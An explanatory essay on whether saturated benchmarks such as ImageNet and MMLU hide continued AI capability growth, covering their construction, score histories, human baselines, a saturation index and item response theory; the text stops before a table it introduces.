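# ImageNet and MMLU at Their Ceilings: Whether Saturated Benchmarks Hide Growth in AI Capability

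## The two tests and how their scores flattened

ImageNet and MMLU are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Researchers use them to compare artificial intelligence models that different groups built at different times. ImageNet tests whether a program can name the object in a photograph, and a competition based on it began in 2010. MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, came out in September 2020 and tests whether a language model can answer multiple-choice exam questions correctly. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue or answer text. An item is one photograph in ImageNet and one question in MMLU. The answer key is the set of answers that the benchmark counts as correct, which in ImageNet are the photographs' labels.

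The best scores on both benchmarks rose fast and then flattened. The ImageNet record reached about 91% in 2021 and gained a tenth of a point the next year. The MMLU record rose from under 50% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023, and in mid-2024 the leading models scored about 88%. Models may have stopped getting better at what the tests measure, or they may have kept improving and the tests could not measure it. Which is likelier depends on details such as where the items came from, how the scoring treats a near miss, and what people score on the same items.

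### What ImageNet asks

The name ImageNet refers to both a large image collection and a benchmark drawn from it. In 2014 the full collection held about 14 million images, sorted under 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The benchmark, ImageNet-1k, is a subset with 1,000 classes, including killer whale, schooner and toyshop. Some classes are more specific than others, and since 2012, 120 of them have been dog breeds. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the benchmark was built. It has about 1.2 million training images, from which a program learns, 50,000 validation images (50 for each class), and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept private.

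To find pictures, the organisers searched several image search engines for WordNet's synonyms for each class and their translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on the results. Each worker saw a definition of the class and a set of candidate pictures, and marked the ones that contained it. Harder classes needed more votes, so confirming a Burmese cat might take five people, more than confirming a cat. The workers only confirmed or rejected the class that a search query had proposed, and a picture that passed got that one label whatever else it showed.

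The organisers' own example of the trouble this causes is a photograph that shows both a strawberry and an apple, with "strawberry" as its only label. A program that answers "apple" has described the picture correctly and still fails the item. Their remedy was to allow five answers. If $C_i$ is the label of image $i$ and $c_{i1}, \dots, c_{i5}$ are the program's five answers, the top-5 error over $N$ images is

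$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j}\, d(c_{ij}, C_i)$$

where $d$ is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they differ. Taking the minimum over the five answers means that a single hit is enough. Top-1 accuracy is stricter: it is the share of images on which the model's first answer matches the answer key. A model that ranks "apple" first and "strawberry" second passes the example item under top-5 and fails it under top-1. Blind guessing earns almost nothing either way, 0.1% on top-1 and 0.5% on top-5.

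In the early competitions top-1 and top-5 ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used top-5 alone. Later researchers went back to top-1, presumably because top-5 errors had become so small. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) still describes top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1k as the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition. Later researchers also usually score their models on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public, instead of the withheld test images. The early and late parts of the ImageNet record therefore use different measures and different images, so joining them into one curve would be misleading.

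### From AlexNet to 91%, and the slow part after

The winning entry of 2010 had a top-5 error of 28.2%, and the 2011 winner had 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep convolutional neural network. This is a many-layered program that learns from examples which visual patterns matter, whereas earlier entrants had designed those patterns by hand. The network, now known as AlexNet, had 60 million adjustable parameters and an error of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Nearly everyone switched to the same kind of network the following year, and by 2014 Google's GoogLeNet had reached 6.7%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., February 2015) reported 4.94%.

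| Year | System | Top-5 error | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC team | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox team | 25.8% | – |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | – |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | – |
| 2015 | Network of He and colleagues | 4.94% | – |
| 2021 | CoAtNet | – | 90.9% |
| 2022 | CoCa | – | 91.0% |
| 2023 | BASIC, trained with Lion | – | 91.1% |
| 2023 | OmniVec | – | 92.4% |
| 2025 | OmniVec2 | – | 93.6% |

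Once top-1 accuracy on ImageNet passed 90%, gains were small. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CoCa*, report 91.0% for their model, compared with 90.2% for Meta Pseudo Labels, 90.5% for ViT-G and 90.9% for CoAtNet. CoCa's lead over CoAtNet is about 50 of the benchmark's 50,000 photographs. The model had 2.1 billion parameters and trained for about five days on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an interview about the university's yearly survey of AI, used ImageNet as its main example of a test on which progress had nearly stopped, with accuracy at 91% in 2021 and 0.1 points higher in 2022.

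*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) set the next record with Lion, a new optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training. The researchers trained an existing image model, BASIC, with Lion and measured its ImageNet accuracy in two ways. With fine-tuning, where the model gets extra training on ImageNet's own labelled pictures before the test, BASIC beat the previous best by 0.1 points. Zero-shot, where it gets no such training and has to match pictures to class names using what it learned elsewhere, it beat the previous best by 2 points. The zero-shot record had been 86.3%, which left more room for improvement, and that may fully explain the larger gain. Still, anyone who followed only the headline number, the fine-tuned score, in early 2023 would have missed the 2-point gain.

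The record has crept up since. *OmniVec* (2023), a system that learns from pictures, video, sound and text together, reached 92.4%. It scored 88.6% before fine-tuning, which produced almost all of its advantage. Srivastava and Sharma (2025) report 93.6% for its successor, *OmniVec2*, which they trained on about twelve kinds of data, including X-ray and infrared images. Scores are therefore flat only relative to earlier progress. The record rose 2.6 points in the three years after CoCa, whereas top-5 error fell by more than 20 points in the five years up to 2015. It is also unclear what the latest gains consist of, since Volkov and colleagues judge about 12% of the original labels to be incorrect.

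### One person's score on ImageNet

The human top-5 error that people quote for ImageNet, 5.1%, comes from a single annotator. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside a list of all 1,000 classes, each with 13 example pictures, and asked the annotator to pick five. Untrained people did badly, mainly because they did not know which classes existed, so the researchers relied on two people who had practised. The first practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, at roughly one a minute, though an unfamiliar dog or monkey could take several minutes. That person's error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same sample. The second practised on 100 images, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0%.

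An error of 5.1% on 1,500 images is about 77 mistakes. Treating the images as a random sample gives a 95% interval from roughly 4.0% to 6.2%. This interval doesn't account for the possibility that a different person would have done better or worse. The 4.94% error reported by He and colleagues is well inside it. Their result was the first published one below the human figure, but they rightly cautioned that it does not show that machine vision beats human vision at recognising objects in general.

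The human error rate of 5.1% seems to understate what people can do. The two annotators both labeled 204 of the images, and their mistakes overlapped little. If an image counts as correct when either annotator got it right, the human error on those images drops to 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet. Although the first annotator and GoogLeNet had nearly equal scores, they made different kinds of mistakes. Fine distinctions between species and breeds accounted for 37% of the annotator's errors and 7% of GoogLeNet's. Another quarter of the annotator's errors came from not knowing that the right class was on the list, which reflects unfamiliarity with ImageNet more than a failure to see what was in the picture. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, but none of the annotator's did.

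A later human study, by Shankar and others in 2020, was more careful. As *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan and colleagues, 2022) describes it, the study tested people on 1,000 images, accepted more than one label per picture, and had a panel of five experts review the human and machine answers. None of this work gives a human score that can be compared directly with the 91%. The 5.1% is a top-5 error on the withheld test images, while the modern record is top-1 accuracy on the validation images.

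### What MMLU asks

By 2020, several language benchmarks had saturated within about a year of their release. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) note in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that models outscored people within a year on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, and about as quickly on its harder replacement, SuperGLUE. They wanted to test knowledge that people acquire through study. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing examination and the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use for graduate admissions. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and US history to professional law. Of its 15,908 questions, 14,079 form the main test, with at least 100 for each subject, and the rest serve as worked examples or for tuning.

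Every MMLU question has four options. An easy one asks how many numbers there are in the list from 25 to 100 and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The correct answer is 76. In a law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a no-trespassing sign, drives up to the house and is injured by an explosive that the owner buried in the driveway. The model has to decide whether the salesman can recover damages, and each option gives a verdict and a legal reason for it. Some of the science questions require several steps of calculation.

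In the original MMLU set-up, the prompt contains a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples and then the question. The model writes no reasoning. The researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and take the most probable letter as its answer. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 43.9% with the solved examples and about 37.7% without them, so MMLU scores from different years are comparable only to the extent that the prompts match.

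Four options also mean that a model with no knowledge gets 25% by guessing, so the useful range of scores starts there rather than at zero. Suppose a test-taker knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest. The expected score is $s = k + (1-k)/4$, so $k = (s - 0.25)/0.75$. GPT-3's 43.9% then corresponds to knowing about 25% of the answers. The assumption is crude, since real test-takers often rule out one or two options, but $k$ gives a fairer idea of how far apart models are than the raw scores do.

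### MMLU scores and the forecasters who misjudged them

Only the largest of GPT-3's four sizes, with 175 billion parameters, scored clearly above random guessing. The other three scored between 24.9% and 26.0%. Accounts of MMLU scores usually start with GPT-3's 43.9%, although the best score in the first paper was 48.9%, by UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained on question-answering data. GPT-3 got 69% on US foreign policy but only 26% on college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects were scientific subjects that require mathematics or calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues expected the test to be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

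In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley and one of MMLU's authors, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Participants predicted the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave full probability distributions, so readers can check their confidence as well as their central guess. For MMLU in June 2022, the central forecast was 57.1%. The actual score was about 68%, which Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) was in the far tail of their forecasts.

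Part of that miss may have come from Hypermind's website, which limited how wide a distribution a participant could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, commented under Steinhardt's post that without the limit the MMLU result might have fallen inside the 90% interval, and put the chance of this at 40% for the forecast Lifland had entered. The forecasters were also too low on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems (12.7% forecast, 50.3% actual), and somewhat too low on a video benchmark. But they were too high on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a program can still recognise small pictures after someone has altered them to mislead it.

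Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU again in the second year. In mid-2022 their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt thought this too low at the time, since combining the strengths of two published models would give about 74.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored 86.4%, according to *Language models surprised us*, a later essay on these forecasts. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt's second review, places that result far outside the Hypermind distribution. Steinhardt's own forecast did better, with GPT-4's score landing at its 66th percentile. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* describes how he made it in July 2022 after an hour's exercise with a research group. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better still. Steinhardt attributed most of the gain to bigger models with more training data and little of it to cleverer prompts.

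According to a comment under the second review, one participant in two forecasting contests skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Published results lag behind those laboratories already have, and when a laboratory releases several months of progress at once, steady improvement can look like a jump.

Progress then slowed. By mid-2024 several of the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, scored about 88%. The best score rose by some 18 points between mid-2022 and GPT-4, and by less than two in the year or so after. By the guessing formula, the share of questions the best model answered without guessing rose from about 57% to 82%, and then to 84%. Three companies with separately trained models reached nearly the same score, so the slowdown is harder to attribute to one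 laboratory's bad year.

By 2025 developers had partly replaced MMLU with harder tests, while vision researchers still routinely report ImageNet scores. The end of the MMLU curve may therefore look flat partly because fewer developers report results. The record rises only when somebody runs the test and publishes a higher score, and a laboratory has little reason to feature MMLU if its model can at best raise the score from 88% to 90%.

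### MMLU's crowdworkers and its imaginary expert

MMLU has two human scores, 55 points apart. The lower one, 34.5%, comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with no special training. By the guessing formula, they knew about one answer in eight. This score is a poor guide to human ability, because hardly anyone can answer questions on law, virology and college mathematics without preparation. Against that baseline, GPT-3 was already "above human level" when the benchmark came out.

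Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the other figure, 89.8% for experts, without having any experts take the test. Where MMLU drew on a real exam, they used the scores of top test-takers. For professional medicine, for example, they used the 95th percentile on the US medical licensing exam, which is around 87%. Where no such statistics existed, they made what they call an educated guess. They then combined the subjects, so the 89.8% represents 57 hypothetical specialists, each near the top of a different field, and no single person would come close to it across the whole test. The estimate is also based on exams that resemble the MMLU questions but are not identical to them.

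Expert accuracy is reasonable to estimate, but the method isn't precise enough to justify a decimal place. Steinhardt's contest rounded the figure to 90%. On a chart, models scoring 88% and 91% fall on different sides of the expert line, but the uncertainty in that line is probably larger than the gap between their scores.

### Three readings of a flat score

The simplest explanation for the flat scores is that ability stopped growing, so newer models are no better at recognising objects or answering exam questions than earlier ones. Scores can stall for this reason at any level. On adversarial CIFAR-10, forecasters expected about 70% for June 2022, and the best result fell short even though there were still some 30 points to gain. For ImageNet and MMLU, this explanation must also account for why progress stopped just below the maximum score on both benchmarks, when it had been so fast at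 slightly lower scores. That is possible, since the last items may be much harder than the rest, and methods do stop producing gains.

On another reading, models kept getting better at what the test measures, but the test had run out of items that could show it. Most items had become easy for every leading model, and many of the rest had a wrong label or a flawed answer key, so a better model could not earn those points. Vanessa Parli of Stanford HAI seems to have had something like this in mind when she said that "there just isn't really any improvement to be made" on such benchmarks and called for more comprehensive ones. If this reading is right, two models with equal scores will score differently once they are given harder items of the same kind.

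The last possibility is that models have mastered the task and have nothing left to gain on it. This is easy to confuse with a shortage of room, because both produce a flat line at the same height. An adult who gets every sum right on a primary-school arithmetic test may go on to learn calculus, and the arithmetic score will stay the same without hiding any growth in arithmetic. Similarly, newer models might write software or read medical scans far better than older ones but be no better at telling a schooner from a killer whale, since the older ones already did that about as well as anyone can. If this is right, old and new models should both score close to perfectly on fresh photographs of ordinary difficulty with trustworthy labels, and differ only on other tasks.

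## What counts as saturation, and how to test for it

People call a benchmark saturated for at least three reasons: models have reached human level on it, scores have reached the highest value it allows, or scores no longer distinguish the best models. These often happen at about the same time, so writers seldom specify which they mean. On ImageNet and MMLU, however, the date of saturation can differ by years depending on the definition.

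### Human level, the ceiling and a tie at the top

By the human-level definition, ImageNet saturated in 2015, though its record kept improving for years. MMLU was saturated from the start if the standard is the crowdworkers' score, but still unsaturated in mid-2024 if it is the estimated expert score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) avoid human baselines in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* because many benchmarks have none and others measure them inconsistently. They add that a benchmark can still distinguish between models that score well above human level.

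The second definition compares scores with the ceiling, the highest score a model can get by answering every item correctly. The ceiling would be 100% if every item had exactly one right answer and the answer key always contained it. Real answer keys have errors, which lower the ceiling by an amount that has to be estimated. Tests without a conventional answer key can have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real software bugs and runs automated checks on each fix. Akhtar and colleagues cite a finding by OpenAI that many of the tasks models often fail have checks that reject working fixes. A developer who assumed a ceiling of 100% would therefore overestimate how much scores could still rise.

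Testing whether the leaders are tied is easier, because it requires only their scores and an estimate of the error in them. But models can tie far below the ceiling, and a large test can distinguish models that are very close to it. On 50,000 images, for example, scores of 97% and 98% differ by about ten standard errors, far more than chance would explain.

Akhtar and colleagues combine the last two definitions. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and the best score is approaching the ceiling. From here on, "saturated" has this meaning.

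### Stagnation and mastery

If the leading models are tied well below the ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call the benchmark stagnated. The models may share a weakness, or the scores may be too noisy to show real differences. Either way, better models or better testing could separate them again. In the conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which models were stuck until a new kind of system came along. Scores on a saturated benchmark can't separate again in this way, because even a much better model has few points left to gain.

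Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself, and even welcome when models can reliably do the task the benchmark was meant to measure. It becomes a problem when models with equal scores still differ in ways that matter, such as how well they handle unfamiliar inputs or how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. These two cases can't be told apart from leaderboard scores alone, so a different test is needed.

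Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that saturation and stagnation are hard to tell apart in practice, because good estimates of the ceiling are rare. An MMLU score of 88% is close to the ceiling if about a tenth of the questions are flawed, but further from it if only a few are.

### The saturation index, step by step

Akhtar and colleagues express the idea of a tie as a number between 0 and 1, called the saturation index. They calculate it from the scores of the top five models, $s_1$ to $s_5$, and the number of test items, $n$.

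The calculation starts with the standard error of each score, which is roughly how much the score would vary if the test had used other items of the same kind. For a score $s$ it is

$$\text{SE}(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{\alpha}$$

An ordinary calculation would use $n$ itself, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. Akhtar and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so a test with 10,000 items counts as if it had 100. The standard error of the gap between the first and fifth models combines their two errors:

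$$\text{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Dividing the gap by this error gives the normalised range, $R = (s_1 - s_5)/\text{SE}_\Delta$, and the index is

$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

If all five models have the same score, $R$ is 0 and $S$ is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, $S$ falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues label values of 0.9 or more as very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 as high, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 as low, and below 0.01 as very low.

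Suppose the best model on MMLU scores 92% and the fifth best 90%. The main test has 14,042 questions in the version that most researchers run, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 118.5. The two products $s(1-s)$ are 0.0736 and 0.09. Dividing their sum, 0.1636, by 118.5 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The 2-point gap is then about 0.54 standard errors, and $S$ is about 0.75, which is high saturation.

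With all 14,042 questions, the standard error is 0.34 points, so the same gap is 5.9 standard errors and $S$ is zero to fourteen decimal places. The values below show how quickly the result changes between these extremes for the same two scores.

| $\alpha$ | Effective number of questions | Standard error of the gap | $R$ | $S$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 118 | 3.7 points | 0.54 | 0.75 | High |
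| 0.6 | 308 | 2.3 points | 0.87 | 0.47 | Moderate |
| 0.7 | 800 | 1.4 points | 1.40 | 0.14 | Low |
| 0.8 | 2,079 | 0.9 points | 2.25 | 0.006 | Very low |
| 1 | 14,042 | 0.3 points | 5.86 | almost 0 | Very low |

Raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.53 would be enough to turn "high" into "moderate". Akhtar and colleagues discount the test size because they don't want the index to depend too strongly on it. This is a reasonable aim, since otherwise almost any gap on a very large test would count as a real difference, however little it mattered. But it doesn't explain why the exponent should be 0.5. In their own sensitivity analysis, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) keep the same label when $\alpha$ is 1. Raising $\alpha$ can only lower $S$, so the other 49 all move towards less saturation.

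### What the index leaves out

The index measures only how close together the leading models' scores are. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling. They acknowledge that the index can be high even when scores are low. The table shows five of their worked examples, and its last column gives the gap between the leaders in ordinary standard errors, with no discount.

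| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | $R$ | $S$ | Gap in undiscounted standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

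The top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2% on Math-500, a set of mathematics problems. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions to keep them out of training data, has an even higher index value than Math-500, although its leaders score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call LiveBench's result stagnation, but they have to use information outside the index to do so. For the same gap between scores, the formula wrongly gives a slightly higher value near 50% than near the ceiling, because $s(1-s)$ is largest at 50%. On a test the size of MMLU, scores of 51% and 49% would give an $S$ of 0.91, compared with 0.75 for 92% and 90%.

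The labels also don't match the paper's own significance test. Akhtar and colleagues treat two models as statistically alike if the gap between them is less than 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% threshold. By that rule, the leaders are tied on all five of these benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions that they say still separates models well. They also say the 6.7-point gap on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, is larger than the uncertainty, but their table gives a standard error of 8.6 points. An ordinary calculation separates the first and fifth models on three of the five benchmarks, but not on LiveBench or Math-500.

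So the index usefully ranks benchmarks by how tightly their leaders cluster, but readers shouldn't rely much on its labels. MMLU is one of the 60 benchmarks in the study. For a test of MMLU's size with a top score of 92%, the "high" label means only that the fifth-best model is within about 2.2 points of the best.

### Errors that more questions do not remove

Sampling error is small on both ImageNet and MMLU. At 90% on MMLU, the standard error of one model's score is 0.25 points, so the 95% interval is about half a point either way. At 91% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the standard error is 0.13 points. CoCa's lead of 0.1 points over CoAtNet in 2022 is well within sampling error, but the later rise of 2.6 points is far outside it. These figures probably overstate the error in a comparison, because they treat the models as if they were tested on different questions. When two models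 answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so much of the sampling error cancels out when their scores are compared.

Sampling error doesn't account for how the test is run. Adding more questions would not have removed the six-point gain that GPT-3 got from solved examples in the prompt. The order of the answers also matters. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, kept the letters A to D in place and shuffled the answers attached to them. A model that knows the material should do equally well, but every model they tested lost accuracy, and some lost more than others. The unequal losses are the bigger problem for comparing models, since an equal loss would leave the gaps between them unchanged.

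Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that small changes to multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, including reordering the options and changing how the model's answer is read off, moved some models by up to eight places on the leaderboard. A change in rank is a poor guide to the size of the change in score, because where many models are within a point or two of each other, a small shift can move one past several others. Ranks near the top of a saturated benchmark are unreliable for the same reason.

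Both studies date from the first half of 2024, and the effects they found may differ in size for current models. Researchers have kept testing for the effect. *The Order Effect* (2025) describes an experiment that shuffles the answers to all 14,042 MMLU questions, with five solved examples in the prompt. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argued in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (February 2026) that strong performance and robustness go together. Akhtar and colleagues summarise that result as a large drop in this kind of brittleness once a benchmark saturates. That makes sense, since a model that is sure of nearly every answer has few close choices that reordering could change. Format effects on MMLU are therefore probably smaller at 90% accuracy than at 60%, although the gaps between leading models have also shrunk.

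In the MMLU example, the saturation index's discount, which counts 118 questions instead of 14,042, has the same effect as adding an independent error of about 2.6 points to each model's score. That seems too much if one group tests every model with the same prompt. It is more plausible when the scores come from different developers who each chose their own set-up, and Akhtar and colleagues report that leaderboards for the same benchmark often differ in set-up and scoring. Even then, a fixed allowance for such differences would be easier to defend than an exponent, because the effect of a prompt doesn't depend on the number of questions.

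A longer test also doesn't remove answer-key errors or contamination (test items appearing in a model's training data). Either can shift a score by more than half a point.

### Sixty benchmarks compared

To find out which benchmarks saturate, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports named 190 benchmarks. The researchers kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring, public documentation and enough leaderboard data, and added others, such as tests in several languages, to fill gaps, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers then recorded 14 properties of each, including its age, size and languages, and how its makers collected the questions.

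Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high. Because the labels depend so much on $\alpha$, the "nearly half" figure reflects this index more than the number of tests that are no longer useful. Comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable, because the same rule applies to all of them.

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers fitted all the properties together. The effect of age is modest. 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and this trend was not statistically significant on its own. The combined model explains about 88% of the variation in the index, but a version that includes interactions has about twenty coefficients for 60 benchmarks, and a model that flexible can fit noise. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that older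 benchmarks are more saturated because developers gradually adapt their models to a fixed test, though they note that their data can't establish the cause. Models also improved over those years, which would produce the same pattern.

The result for test size follows partly from the formula. If the scores stay the same and the number of items quadruples, $R^2$ doubles and $S$ is squared, so an index of 0.75 drops to 0.56 without any change in the models. The association with test size is therefore not independent evidence that large tests stay useful for longer. There is still a good reason to build a larger test, because it measures small gaps more precisely.

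Several common remedies for saturation showed no clear benefit. Benchmarks that require a written answer were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual tests looked more resistant than English-only ones, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average compared with 49. But tests written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced tests of similar age. MMLU, which students compiled from existing exam material, doesn't clearly belong to either group.

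The study's best-known negative result, that private test sets don't help, rests on thin evidence. Keeping the questions secret should prevent models from learning the answers during training, but the slides by Akhtar and Reuel list its protection against saturation as a myth. The conference version of *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) counts eight private benchmarks and 52 public ones, and the latest version counts only four private and 56 public. If two out of four private benchmarks were saturated, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from about 7% to 93%, so a sample that small could easily miss a large benefit. Even perfect secrecy might make little difference to this index, because it can't prevent saturation caused by models actually getting better at the test.

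### Saturation one item at a time

A benchmark's overall score may not show how many of its items still separate models. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested this for 18 benchmarks that ask questions about images, giving all 23,250 items to 12 models from five companies, ranging from small, cheap models to flagship ones. On 49.7% of the items, the models' average accuracy was above 90%. Those items add nearly the same amount to every model's score.

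Yuan and colleagues then built a smaller benchmark in three stages. They first removed 9,465 items that models could often answer without the image. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, models that never saw the diagrams got 66.7% right. Such items don't test what they were written to test, so models can score high on them without mastery. Next they removed the remaining items with average accuracy above 90%, which left 8,831. Finally, a panel of five models flagged items with wrong answers, ambiguous wording or unreliable scoring, and human experts confirmed 1,569 of them. Removing these left 7,262 items, under a third of the original pool.

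Saturation varied widely between the source benchmarks. The second stage removed 74.1% of the items still left in CountBench, which tests object counting, and none of those in ZeroBench, which its makers designed to be nearly impossible. Very low accuracy also needed checking. Of the 695 items that none of the 12 models ever answered correctly, 27.8% were defective, which made the remaining items look harder as a group than they were.

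Yuan and colleagues report that the shorter benchmark separates models 78% better. They measure separation with the coefficient of variation, which divides the spread of the scores by their average. Removing the easy items lowered the average by 20.3 points, and most of the 78% comes from that drop. The gap between the five best and five worst of the 27 models they tested grew by 20%, from 26.9 to 32.3 points. At the top, where saturation matters most, the best model's lead over the fifth best grew by about half, from 7.3 to 11.1 points.

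The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the full and filtered pools. Saturated items had mostly shrunk the gaps between models without putting them in the wrong order, though there were exceptions, such as GPT-5, which dropped from fifth place to eighth. Which items count as saturated depends on the models in the panel, so a stronger panel would remove more of them. The 18 benchmarks included neither MMLU nor ImageNet, so the 49.7% figure can't be assumed to hold for either. The same count would be easy to make for both, given each model's answers to the individual items.

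## Why a score near its ceiling barely moves when ability grows

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that if a really good model scores 100% on a benchmark, an extremely good one will score 100% too. People who think that ImageNet and MMLU hide growth usually argue that scores have an upper bound and that the curve relating score to ability flattens near that bound, so ability could keep growing while the score hardly moved.

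### What the argument can prove

No model can score above 100%, so if ability can grow without limit, the curve relating score to ability has to level off somewhere. That limit doesn't determine whether the curve levels off gradually or abruptly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared a smooth S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Each explained about 86% or 87% of the variation in scores.

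Gains shrink well before the ceiling on the S-curve, but on the straight line they stay the same size until the score reaches the ceiling, so a score that stalled five points short would mean that ability had stalled too. The S-curve is more plausible for a test as varied as MMLU, because models should get the few hardest questions right only slowly as their ability grows. But that is a judgement about the questions, and the scores alone don't show which shape is right.

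Even if we grant both premises, they show only that growth is possible. A score near the ceiling would probably stay flat whether ability kept growing or stopped. If anything, a flat score is slight evidence against growth. Suppose someone starts out thinking growth and no growth equally likely, and believes the score had a 60% chance of staying flat if ability grew and a 90% chance if it didn't. After seeing the flat score, they should put the chance of growth at 40%. The nearer the score is to the ceiling, the closer together those two chances of staying flat are, and the weaker the evidence from a flat score.

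Ho and colleagues describe the same problem at the bottom of the scale. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Detecting that difference requires an easier test. Similarly, detecting growth near a ceiling requires a harder test or one with a more reliable answer key.

### The logistic curve

Item response theory makes the argument precise enough to calculate with. It is a family of statistical models, in use since the 1950s, that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together from their right and wrong answers. Allan Birnbaum's chapter *Some Latent Trait Models* (1968) sets out the version that most later work builds on. The probability that someone of ability $\theta$ gets an item right is

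$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is how steeply the curve rises near that difficulty. The floor $c$ is the chance of a correct guess, about 0.25 on MMLU. Birnbaum motivates it with the same know-or-guess assumption that underlies the guessing formula for MMLU. The fraction with the exponential describes how the share of known answers grows with ability. Its logistic shape is partly for convenience, since it is easier to handle than the cumulative normal curve that earlier theorists used and stays within one percentage point of it.

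Birnbaum's curve rises all the way to 100%. In 1981 Barton and Lord added an upper limit, $d$, to allow for slips by very able people. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, apply this version to AI benchmarks, where a wrong answer key has the same effect: even the strongest model keeps missing the item. For a whole benchmark, with steepness set to 1, the curve becomes

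$$\text{score} = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty})}}$$

Applying a single item's curve to a whole test is a common simplification. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also uses Birnbaum's curve for a model's expected score on an entire subtask. This is exact only if all the items share one curve. If they vary in difficulty, the combined curve is less steep in the middle and approaches its ceiling more gradually.

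The table below uses a floor of 25% and an illustrative upper limit of 93.5%. The last column divides each gain by its sampling error on a test with MMLU's 14,042 questions.

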